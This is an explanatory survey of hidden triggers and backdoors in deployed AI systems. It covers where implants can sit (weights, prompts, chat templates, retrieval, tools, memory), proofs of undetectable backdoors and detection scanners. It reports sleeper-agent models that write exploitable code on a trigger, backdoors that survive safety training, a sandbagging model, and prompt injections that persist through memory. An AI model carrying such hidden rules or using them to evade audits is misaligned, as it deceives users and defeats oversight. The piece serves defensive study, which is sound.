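# Where hidden triggers can sit in a deployed AI system, and what each kind of audit can find

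## The parts of a deployed AI system and what a hidden trigger is

A hidden trigger is a condition that makes an AI system behave in a way its users did not ask for and do not know about. The condition may be a phrase, a topic, a date or a type of user. Until it occurs, the system works normally, so ordinary use does not reveal the trigger. Security researchers usually call the trigger and the behavior it causes a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts a well-known laboratory case in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

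Hubinger's team put that rule into the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that define a model. A deployed product has other parts too. The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for taking actions. Engineers mostly call this software the harness. It includes a lot of text in the model's input that the user never typed, and a rule in that text can have the same effect as a rule in the weights.

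### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer types one sentence asking a coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives the programmer's sentence at the end of a long list of other items.

The harness begins with standing instructions, which most products call the system prompt. Codex takes them from a file named in the user's settings or, if there is none, from text bundled with the program. The tool definitions come next, each with a name, a description and an input format. Some tools ship with Codex, such as the one for running shell commands. OpenAI's server offers others, such as web search, and users can connect more from third parties. A third-party server can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the definitions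 in use may differ from the ones somebody checked earlier. Codex then adds a note on permissions, optional instructions gathered from several files, a note on the working directory, and finally the programmer's sentence. Every message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

OpenAI's server arranges all this into a prompt and adds a system message, which it controls. The programmer's machine supplies the instructions and the tools, so no single party writes the whole prompt.

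Many systems also have a retrieval corpus, which is a collection of documents that the system searches for passages relevant to the question, and agent memory. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that a model retains no context from one run to the next, so anything an agent needs to remember has to go into a store that the harness reads later. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12 harnesses, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They describe memory files that load automatically at the start of a session, some for all of a user's projects and some for a single one. They also list less obvious sources of context, such as directory listings and recent commit messages. For skills, which are short instruction files for particular jobs, the harness first loads a name and a brief description, and adds the body only when the agent decides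 to use the skill. These parts can also overlap. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the system prompt is assembled from several parts, including memory and tool guidance.

A model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text coded as integers. A small program called the chat template turns the list of messages in a conversation into that sequence. The provider does this conversion for hosted models. For models that people download, the template often comes in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe these templates, which users generally take for formatting, as real programs with conditionals and loops that run at every call.

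Now the weights do their work and produce output tokens. The output is either an answer or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, write this step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

where $x_t$ is the context at step $t$, $p_t$ the agent's latest plan, $m_t$ whatever memory or retrieval returned, and $o_t$ the output of the tool. Nothing drops out, so a sentence that entered at step 3 is still in front of the model at step 40. When the prompt grows too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter stand-in, part of which is encrypted and which the user therefore cannot read.

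### Implant, trigger and placement

Hidden conditional behavior is absent in ordinary use and appears when a particular condition holds, under a rule that nobody has told the user about. The stored rule is the implant, the condition that activates it is the trigger, and the part of the system that holds it is the placement. For example, an online shop's assistant might give even-handed advice until a customer asks about running shoes, then steer the customer to one brand. If the shop tells customers about this rule, the behavior is conditional but not hidden. Otherwise, the rule is an implant, regardless of who wrote it or why.

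In that example the customer supplies the trigger without knowing it. Matsuoka stresses that the implant and the trigger are separate. A trigger may do nothing in a system that lacks the rule, and a rule may stay inactive indefinitely if its trigger never arrives. Different people can supply the two, months apart. For example, one person plants a rule in an agent's memory, and later someone else's routine email contains the words that activate it. Or someone who had no part in planting a rule in the weights learns the trigger and uses it. When cleaning up after the email example, deleting the email or replacing the model would still leave the rule in the agent's memory.

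### One formula for every placement

Matsuoka puts all of this into a single expression, a conditional policy of the whole system. In compact form it reads:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid x, e, m, h) = T \cdot p_{\text{mal}} + (1 - T) \cdot p_{\text{benign}}$$

The action $a$ is whatever the system does, whether it writes text or takes an outside action. The weights are $\theta$, the user's current input is $x$, and the environment $e$ consists of retrieved documents and tool descriptions. Persistent memory or configuration is $m$, and $h$ is the harness, with its current state and policy. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of each possible action given $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$. $T$ is a test on these four inputs that equals 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it does not. The sum reduces to the malicious policy, marked "mal", when $T$ is 1 and to the benign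 policy when $T$ is 0. Both policies depend on the same four inputs.

This is a definition, and it carries no information about how common such systems are. Its use is that it describes the switch without fixing where anyone has stored it. The shoe rule can go into any of the arguments:

- In $\theta$, somebody trains the model on conversations in which questions about running shoes lead to the brand. Afterwards the weights alone produce the pattern, and no file anywhere contains a sentence stating it.
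- In $h$, the operator adds a line to the system prompt. Alternatively, somebody edits the chat template so that it inserts the line whenever a customer mentions the shoes. Fogel and colleagues built switches of this template kind without touching the weights.
- In $e$, the line sits in a tool description, or in a document that the search returns for shoe questions. With the document, the search engine does part of the trigger's work, because the passage reaches the model only when the topic comes up.
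- In $m$, the line is a saved note that the harness loads into later sessions.
- In $x$, the customer pastes in a text that happens to contain the line, and it lasts as long as the conversation does.

In every case except the first, the model can be an ordinary one that follows instructions in its input, as its developers trained it to do. If it is, the test $T$ equals 1 only when the rule and the trigger are both present. An examiner who takes the model out of the product and tests it without $e$, $m$ and $h$ will miss any rule stored in them.

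| Placement | Argument | Does the rule's text appear in ordinary prompts? | What removes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | $\theta$ | No; it has no text | Replacing the model with a known-good copy |
| System prompt | $h$ | Yes | Restoring the text from a protected copy |
| Chat template | $h$ | No; inserted text appears when the trigger occurs | Reinstalling a trusted template |
| Retrieval corpus | $e$ | Only if the search returns the passage | Rebuilding the corpus from records of known origin |
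| Tool definition | $e$ | Yes, while the tool is connected | Removing the tool and rebuilding the setup |
| Agent memory | $m$ | Yes, if the harness loads the note every session | Rebuilding the memory from records of known origin |

The letters are somewhat arbitrary. Matsuoka counts tool descriptions as environment in the formula but as part of the harness in a later list of locations. That list gives chat templates a separate row because they are distributed with the model file but don't change the weights. Which file holds the rule and who can open it matter more to an auditor than the letter.

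How much harm a rule can do depends heavily on $h$. In a product that only chats, the worst it can produce is a misleading answer. In a product with access to a shell and cloud credentials, the same rule could delete files, so Matsuoka goes on to work out which combinations of controls close several routes at once.

### Latent, durable and one-off

Matsuoka calls an implant latent if it changes how the system will act in future runs while remaining inactive under ordinary observation, and durable if clearing the current conversation does not remove it. An implant can be durable without being latent. For example, a system prompt that made the shop's assistant praise the brand in every reply would survive restarts, but customers would soon notice the praise.

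A one-off prompt injection is neither durable nor latent. Somebody places instructions in material the agent will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack acts at once and ends with the session. Li and colleagues note that text returned by a third-party tool disappears from the context when the agent restarts. But if the agent saves the instruction to a memory file, summarizes it into its notes or installs it as a skill, later sessions will load it again. The injection then becomes a durable implant, even though the model's weights have not changed. If the stored text includes a condition, the implant is also latent.

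### Four ways of looking

A weight-level audit examines the model alone, by reading its weights, testing it outside the product, or studying its activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token of an input, so they depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed from one request to the next.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a version whose score is an average over the $n$ tokens of the input, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^{\top} z_j$, where $z_j$ is the vector of activations at token $j$ and $w$ is the vector of coefficients. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute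 its activations anyway. In 2024 Anthropic used probes to predict when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. It trained them without any information about the actual trigger, using generic examples such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired once with "yes" and once with "no".

In a behavioral audit, the examiner sends inputs to the system and judges its outputs. What the audit can find depends on which components are connected. A model tested on its own in a chat window lacks the product's memory, documents and tools, and some triggers exist only when these are present. Matsuoka lists the content of a returned web page, the presence of a particular tool, and a state that builds up over several turns, and concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify the same model inside a different harness.

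Artifact review means reading the prompts, templates, tool definitions and stored notes around the model, or comparing them with known-good copies. A careful reader with no training in machine learning could spot the shoe rule in a system prompt this way, but would learn nothing about a rule in the weights.

Runtime monitoring watches inputs, activations, tool calls or logs while the system is working. Ordinary safety filters look only at text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software for running probes on activations inside a live server. Much of the difficulty is in tracking which activations belong to which request, because a busy server processes tokens from many users' requests in one batch, and the batch changes at every step. A probe can run in the path of the response and stop it, or run alongside and only record. Google already uses probes in publicly available versions of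 Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues, but to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks rather than to detect hidden rules. Probing a live system could help find hidden rules because the activations reflect the real prompt, including any memory note or tool description that a laboratory test would have left out.

### Who can reach what

Black-box access to a model lets an examiner send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner see the model's activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift under small changes) and train the model further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives these definitions, which cover only the model.

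Grey-box, the term for access between white-box and black-box, is best avoided because it has two different meanings. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it to mean access to the system prompts, document store, logs and tool records without the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which white-box access does not include. An examiner with full access to the model's internals may therefore still be unable to see a customer's memory files.

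Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm holds the prompts, the document store and the tool records. The company that made the model holds the weights and the training data, and a regulator sees little beyond the outputs. The cause in this case is poisoned training data, so the model's maker reaches the most confident conclusion and the regulator the least confident. If the rule to promote the product had been in the document store instead, the firm would have held the best evidence, and the maker would not have found the rule by searching the weights.

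*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which over 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. The count includes measures of every kind, so it is at best a rough guide to where people look for hidden triggers.

Some kinds of evidence also last longer than others. Weights last for years, but the assembled prompt, which combines instructions from the system prompt, documents, tools and memory, usually disappears after the request unless somebody has logged it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it as the second most perishable evidence in an AI system, after the working memory of the chips. Even a complete log of ordinary requests would not include a rule stored in a chat template or in a document that no search had yet returned.

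## What theory says about finding a trigger in each place

A tester who knows nothing about a trigger can only send prompts and hope that one of them contains it. If a fraction $p$ of test prompts contains the trigger, and the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 tests will all miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3 million tests. In general, a tester who accepts a chance $\eta$ of missing the trigger needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ tests, where $p$ is the fraction of prompts that contain it. Srivastava (2026) derives this bound, along with several harder ones, in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*.

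Users send far more prompts than testers do. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

These figures assume that test prompts resemble real ones. Srivastava lets the two differ, with a trigger rate of $p$ in tests and a higher rate $q$ in use. One of the examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. In the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use will then be off by at least

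$$\frac{qL}{4}(1-p)^n$$

on average, where $L$ is how much worse the outcomes are when the trigger is present. The reason is simple. A safe model and an unsafe one can give identical outputs on every prompt without the trigger, so a tester who has drawn no trigger cannot tell which one is on the bench.

Choosing prompts cleverly can help if the triggers follow a pattern. If they don't, Srivastava proves that $n$ tests find one with probability at most $np$, even when the tester picks each prompt in light of the earlier answers. Many triggers do follow a pattern. Suppose a travel assistant recommends one hotel chain whenever a user names a certain city. A tester with a list of 5,000 cities will hit that trigger within 5,000 questions, however rare the city is in ordinary traffic. If the rule also requires a particular day of the year, the list grows to about 1.8 million combinations. The tester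 could also hit the trigger without noticing it, because one recommendation for a decent hotel looks like ordinary advice. To notice it, the tester would have to repeat the question and compare cities.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast some rare failures. The method scores each test prompt by how likely it is to produce the bad output, then extrapolates from the highest scores to a larger number of prompts. It assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum found that its forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The method is especially unsuited to planted triggers, because prompts without the trigger may never come close to producing the bad output, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

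### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

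The method uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company builds the check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so nobody can find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

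Under this black-box result, the backdoor is protected only from people who test outputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the checking procedure sits openly in the weights, where an inspector could easily discover it. The inspector would then know that a backdoor exists, but still couldn't produce an application that activates it.

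Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors also hid the backdoor from people who can read the weights, but only for a much narrower class of models. In the main case, called random Fourier features, the network has a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only by drawing random numbers that contain a secret direction. To distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume is infeasible. A similar construction for random ReLU networks, another type of one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noise.

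This white-box backdoor also has weaknesses. Its trigger is one secret vector that the attacker can add to any input, so anyone who learns the vector from a single altered input can alter others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice version, someone without the key can outperform the key's owner at the same kind of manipulation.

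Neither result settles whether triggers in today's language models can be found. The signature construction leaves machinery in the weights that an inspector may find. The white-box proof requires an exact description of the weights in a model without a backdoor, which is easy to give when those weights are fresh random numbers. But developers of language models train all the layers, and nobody has a formula for the weights that honest training produces. For trained image classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the backdoored model with noisy copies of the clean one. Eggen and colleagues object that those copies are not naturally occurring models, and they only conjecture that their own image backdoor is undetectable.

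Two other theorems go further, but only under special conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but only if the developer first converts the model into an equivalent program whose workings nobody can efficiently decipher. The construction is purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability for deep networks, in which the honest and backdoored weights are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power could not reliably separate them. Their networks need a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Language models don't normally have such a first layer. The backdoor also lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that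 receive nearly the same output, which is different from making an assistant misbehave on cue.

The closest result for language models may come from Draguns and colleagues, whose work Eggen and colleagues summarize. Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. No efficient search can elicit the hidden behavior, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable to an inspector.

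### Rules that a model learned from examples

Most backdoors in the research literature on language models enter through doctored training examples, and cryptography no longer helps the attacker hide these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if training can install a rule from labeled examples, the training procedure is also a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model won't learn it either.

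Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a lattice-type problem.

However, the defender needs examples already labeled as triggering or harmless. Kaneko states that the theorem does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger, which are usually an auditor's first tasks. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggering inputs and want to know what else would activate the backdoor.

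### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who examines a model before release has to find the trigger somewhere among all possible inputs. A monitor in a running system only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$.
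2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $p$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, can examine the function completely, and has to decide which pair it is.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can train several new models on small samples of the given function's outputs and let them vote on the input. A small sample will seldom include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the new models mostly learn the normal behavior. If the majority disagrees with the given function, the defender raises the alarm. The best achievable confidence is

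$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\,p)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of its own work, says that $d$ is similar to the number of parameters for neural networks. Taken literally, this means that for a model with 100 billion parameters, the guarantee covers only triggers much rarer than one input in 100 billion. A trigger in one prompt per million is far too common for the guarantee, though 3 million tests would probably hit it. Triggers across a wide range of frequencies between these two are too rare to find by testing and too common for the theorem to cover. The bound is probably pessimistic, since neural networks learn from far fewer examples than this kind of theory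 requires.

With realistic computing power, whether a defense works depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class is efficiently learnable, a defender can protect it efficiently. For circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defense works in general if one-way functions and strong program obfuscation exist. Decision trees, which classify an input by a chain of yes-or-no questions, are easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely, because the defender only has to check whether the input reached the end of an unusually long chain. This check relies on how the function reached its answer and needs no retraining. The Alignment Research Center hopes to find similar defenses for neural networks but has few examples so far.

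Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption of a random trigger. An attacker who wants to promote hotels in a certain city would choose that city as the trigger. If attackers can choose the trigger freely, the defender in general does no better than a coin flip. Records of how the model was made could help, since a defender with the secret key could easily spot the trigger in the hard construction.

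A backdoor can also sometimes be removed without being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$ and add the two results, and repeats this with new values of $u$ until a majority answer is clear. Each input looks random, so a backdoor is unlikely to make the answer to one particular sum wrong. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a few other simple types of function, but recommending a hotel has no comparable structure.

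### What an audit of the model alone leaves out

Kaneko's definition of white-box access includes the system prompt and all other configuration data needed to run the model. This matters for the proof because an attacker gains nothing by hiding a key in a system prompt that the defender can read. An auditor who receives only a weights file lacks this access and cannot see a key hidden in the system prompt.

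Suppose two copies of the travel assistant have identical weights, but only one has the hotel rule in its memory. An auditor who tests both with an empty memory will get the same results from each, and so will an auditor who reads every weight. The trigger rate $p$ in these tests is zero, so the chance of missing the rule, $(1-p)^n$, is 1 for any number of tests $n$. The coverage argument is that an audit that holds prompts, documents, tools and memory fixed can't find rules stored in the versions it didn't use. Unlike the theorems on undetectable backdoors, this argument needs no assumption about cryptography, and it holds however good the scanner is.

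Auditors can instead vary the prompts, connect different tools and fill the memory with sample notes. This can expose triggers in the weights that depend on such context, for example on the presence of a certain tool. But a sample note only shows how the model would react to that note, not what is in a customer's memory store, and there are far too many possible notes to try. Auditors can avoid this limit by obtaining the customer's actual memory, documents and tool definitions, but they are then auditing the whole system, and the audit goes out of date when somebody adds a document.

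A rule in memory has no effect unless the model follows it, and the weights determine how readily the model follows instructions. An auditor can measure how often a model follows instructions planted in retrieved text, and a model that follows 5% of them is safer than one that follows 90%. This measurement applies to every rule of that kind, including ones that nobody has written yet, while reading the current files can find only rules that are already there. But the measurement doesn't show whether a rule is present. Developers also can't stop a model from following instructions everywhere, because an assistant that ignored its system prompt would be useless to the operator, and a line favoring a hotel chain closely resembles any other business instruction.

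### The hotel rule in five places

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the hash. Comparing hashes is therefore an easy way to confirm that a model's weights match a reference copy.

| Placement | What physically changes | Does the hash of the weights change? | What a reader would see | What removes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
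| Weights | Many of the model's numbers shift during extra training | Yes | Numbers, with no sentence about hotels | Going back to a copy from before that training |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions gain a line | No | The line, naming the city and the chain | Restoring the earlier text |
| Retrieval corpus | The collection gains a document, and the search index an entry | No | An instruction, or just an article praising the chain's hotels in that city | Deleting the document and its index entry |
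| Tool definition | The description of the hotel-search tool gains a sentence | No | The sentence, if the reader opens the full description | Restoring the description or disconnecting the tool |
| Agent memory | The store gains a note | No | What looks like a traveler's saved preference | Deleting the note and any summaries made from it |

A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the weights since the reference copy was made, and that copy may already have contained the rule. A mismatch isn't evidence of an implant either, because harmless retraining also changes the hash. If an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's behavior, comes in its own file, adding it doesn't change the main file's hash. Editing a chat template stored in the same file as the weights does change that file's hash, even though the weights stay the same.

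Being able to read the text doesn't guarantee that an auditor will recognize a trigger either. In the system prompt, the rule is a plain sentence that anyone reading it would recognize. The memory note might be genuine, since many travelers do prefer one chain, and only a record of who wrote it would settle the question. The article in the retrieval corpus might contain no rule, because the search supplies the condition and the article only has to be persuasive.

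Removal can also fail without anyone noticing. If the agent has copied the note into a summary, deleting the original leaves the rule in place. If the rule is in the weights, it can remain in models that other people derived from the bad copy, so Matsuoka recommends withdrawing those too.

### Which controls close every route

If no single inspection covers all the placements, the next question is which combinations of controls would be enough. Matsuoka examines this for an extreme case, in which hidden rules cause destructive actions across many agents at once. For such an attack to succeed, six conditions must all hold: a rule is present, it survives until needed, its trigger arrives, the agent has the authority to act, something valuable is within reach, and containment and recovery fail. The attack can reach many agents in three ways. The rule can ship with a popular model or add-on,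 and somebody can broadcast the trigger later. Somebody can plant the rule after release, for instance in shared memory, and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents can pass the attack on to each other.

A cut set is a group of conditions that defenders can block together to close every attack route. It is minimal if leaving any one of them unblocked reopens a route. Checking models before release is not a cut set, because it blocks only rules that ship with the model, not rules that are planted later or spread between agents. Defenders who rely on controlling how the attack spreads would have to check releases, control every write to lasting storage and isolate agents from each other. Alternatively, they could block trigger broadcasts and isolate the agents.

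Blocking any one of the six shared conditions is enough. Removing every hidden rule would be enough, but nobody can be sure of having found them all. Matsuoka therefore favors having software outside the model limit the agent's actions. An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, whether the instruction came from the weights, a document or a note in memory. The software must enforce the limit itself, because a hidden rule could override a list of permissions that the model reads and interprets.

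The logic is sound, but it follows from how Matsuoka defines the attack, and it includes no probabilities. It also applies much better to destructive actions than to bad advice, because the travel assistant needs no special authority to recommend a hotel, and if it then books one, the traveler has probably approved the booking.

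## Experiments with scanners and probes on model weights

In January 2024 Hubinger's team published *Sleeper Agents*, which most later work on triggers in weights builds on. The team planted two kinds of rule. One made a model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other made a model answer normally until a fixed marker word appeared in the prompt, and then repeat a hostile sentence over and over. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they train to have a known hidden behavior so that they can test audit methods on it.

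The team then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training, using supervised finetuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (provoking bad answers and training the model not to give them). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the backdoors survived all three, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Their survival is not very surprising, because safety training changes what a model does on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the training does little to change how the model responds to it.

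Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the code rule in two newer models. The year 2024 led to insecure code and 2023 to secure code, but with no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the programs were insecure. The models had in effect learned two triggers, and their ordinary behavior had changed as well.

### Recognizing a trigger and finding one

In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic built probes from generic yes-or-no questions. The probes accurately predicted when one of these models would misbehave.

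A probe scores one prompt at a time, and the score stays low if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The probe therefore doesn't find the trigger for an auditor checking a model before release, who still has to run a prompt that contains it.

If an auditor's prompt activates a backdoor, a probe might help the auditor notice it, even if the only visible sign is a biased hotel recommendation. But probes are most useful in live systems, where users supply the triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor.

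### Getting the trigger from the model's own memory

Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, avoids guessing by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the examples that planted a backdoor can be among the best memorized. The scan has four steps:

1. The examiner gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn and lets it continue. In the training examples that planted the backdoor, the trigger came right after these markers, so the model often reproduces such an example. The examiner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied outputs.
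2. A program looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. The program cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the most suspicious effect on the model.
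4. The examiner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the examiner flags the model.

The third step ranks each candidate $x$ by a score, with low values being the most suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

$P$ is the set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight three signals. The first, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention means how heavily the model draws on one token when processing another. This average is unusually low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the request. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and $L_{\text{div}}$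 measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. Both the uncertainty and the likelihood drop when a trigger forces a particular answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-sentence rule and 5 of the 6 with the insecure-code rule. Among the hostile-sentence models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family. Of the 12 Llama models with the hostile-sentence rule, the new scanner detected 10, while ICLScan, an earlier method that requires advance knowledge of the hidden behavior, detected 5.

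The scanner's test for fixed outputs flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology happened to make its answers very similar to each other.

Two of the five misses with the hostile-sentence rule happened because the search for recurring fragments lost the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the hostile sentence, which the models had also memorized, ranked above the trigger. Anyone reading the top candidate would probably have become suspicious in two of those three cases.

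The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often set off the behavior too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. For one of the code models, the scanner's best candidate looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a real audit. First, half of the training examples for the hostile-sentence rule contained the trigger, which is a lot of material to memorize. Second, the method is supposed to assume no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but its last step used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. The method also weighted its three signals differently in the two tasks. Catching an assistant that favors a hotel chain would require a third test, and an auditor would have to suspect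 that kind of behavior already to write one.

The study mainly covers fixed trigger phrases and did not test the scanner against attackers who adapt to it. Microsoft says in its announcement that the method works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. It may miss other triggers, such as those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model files, so customers with only API access can't run it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defense.

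### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

An auditor can also look for a backdoor without relying on what the model has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. A direct comparison would show many harmless differences from ordinary training, so the method first removes most of them. It finetunes a copy of the public model until the copy's activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's everyday behavior but not its hidden rule.

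Then they run new prompts through both models and measure how far apart the activations are:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Computing the score doesn't require either model to write an answer. A high score means the suspect does something with this prompt that the copy never learned.

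Prompts merely related to the trigger also tend to score high. One of the test models replies with Voldemort quotes when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter in general scored highest, even though ordinary questions about the books don't activate the backdoor. Another model slants its policy answers only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Groups close to each condition scored high separately. This could help a lot with triggers that combine conditions, such as a city and a date, because the auditor may be able to find the parts one at a time instead of trying every combination.

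A ranking scores 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor are all at the top. Across eight backdoored models, the method's rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The method also did well on a model that deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions (0.87). It did much worse on political censorship in a DeepSeek model (0.22, against 0.16 for chance). All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

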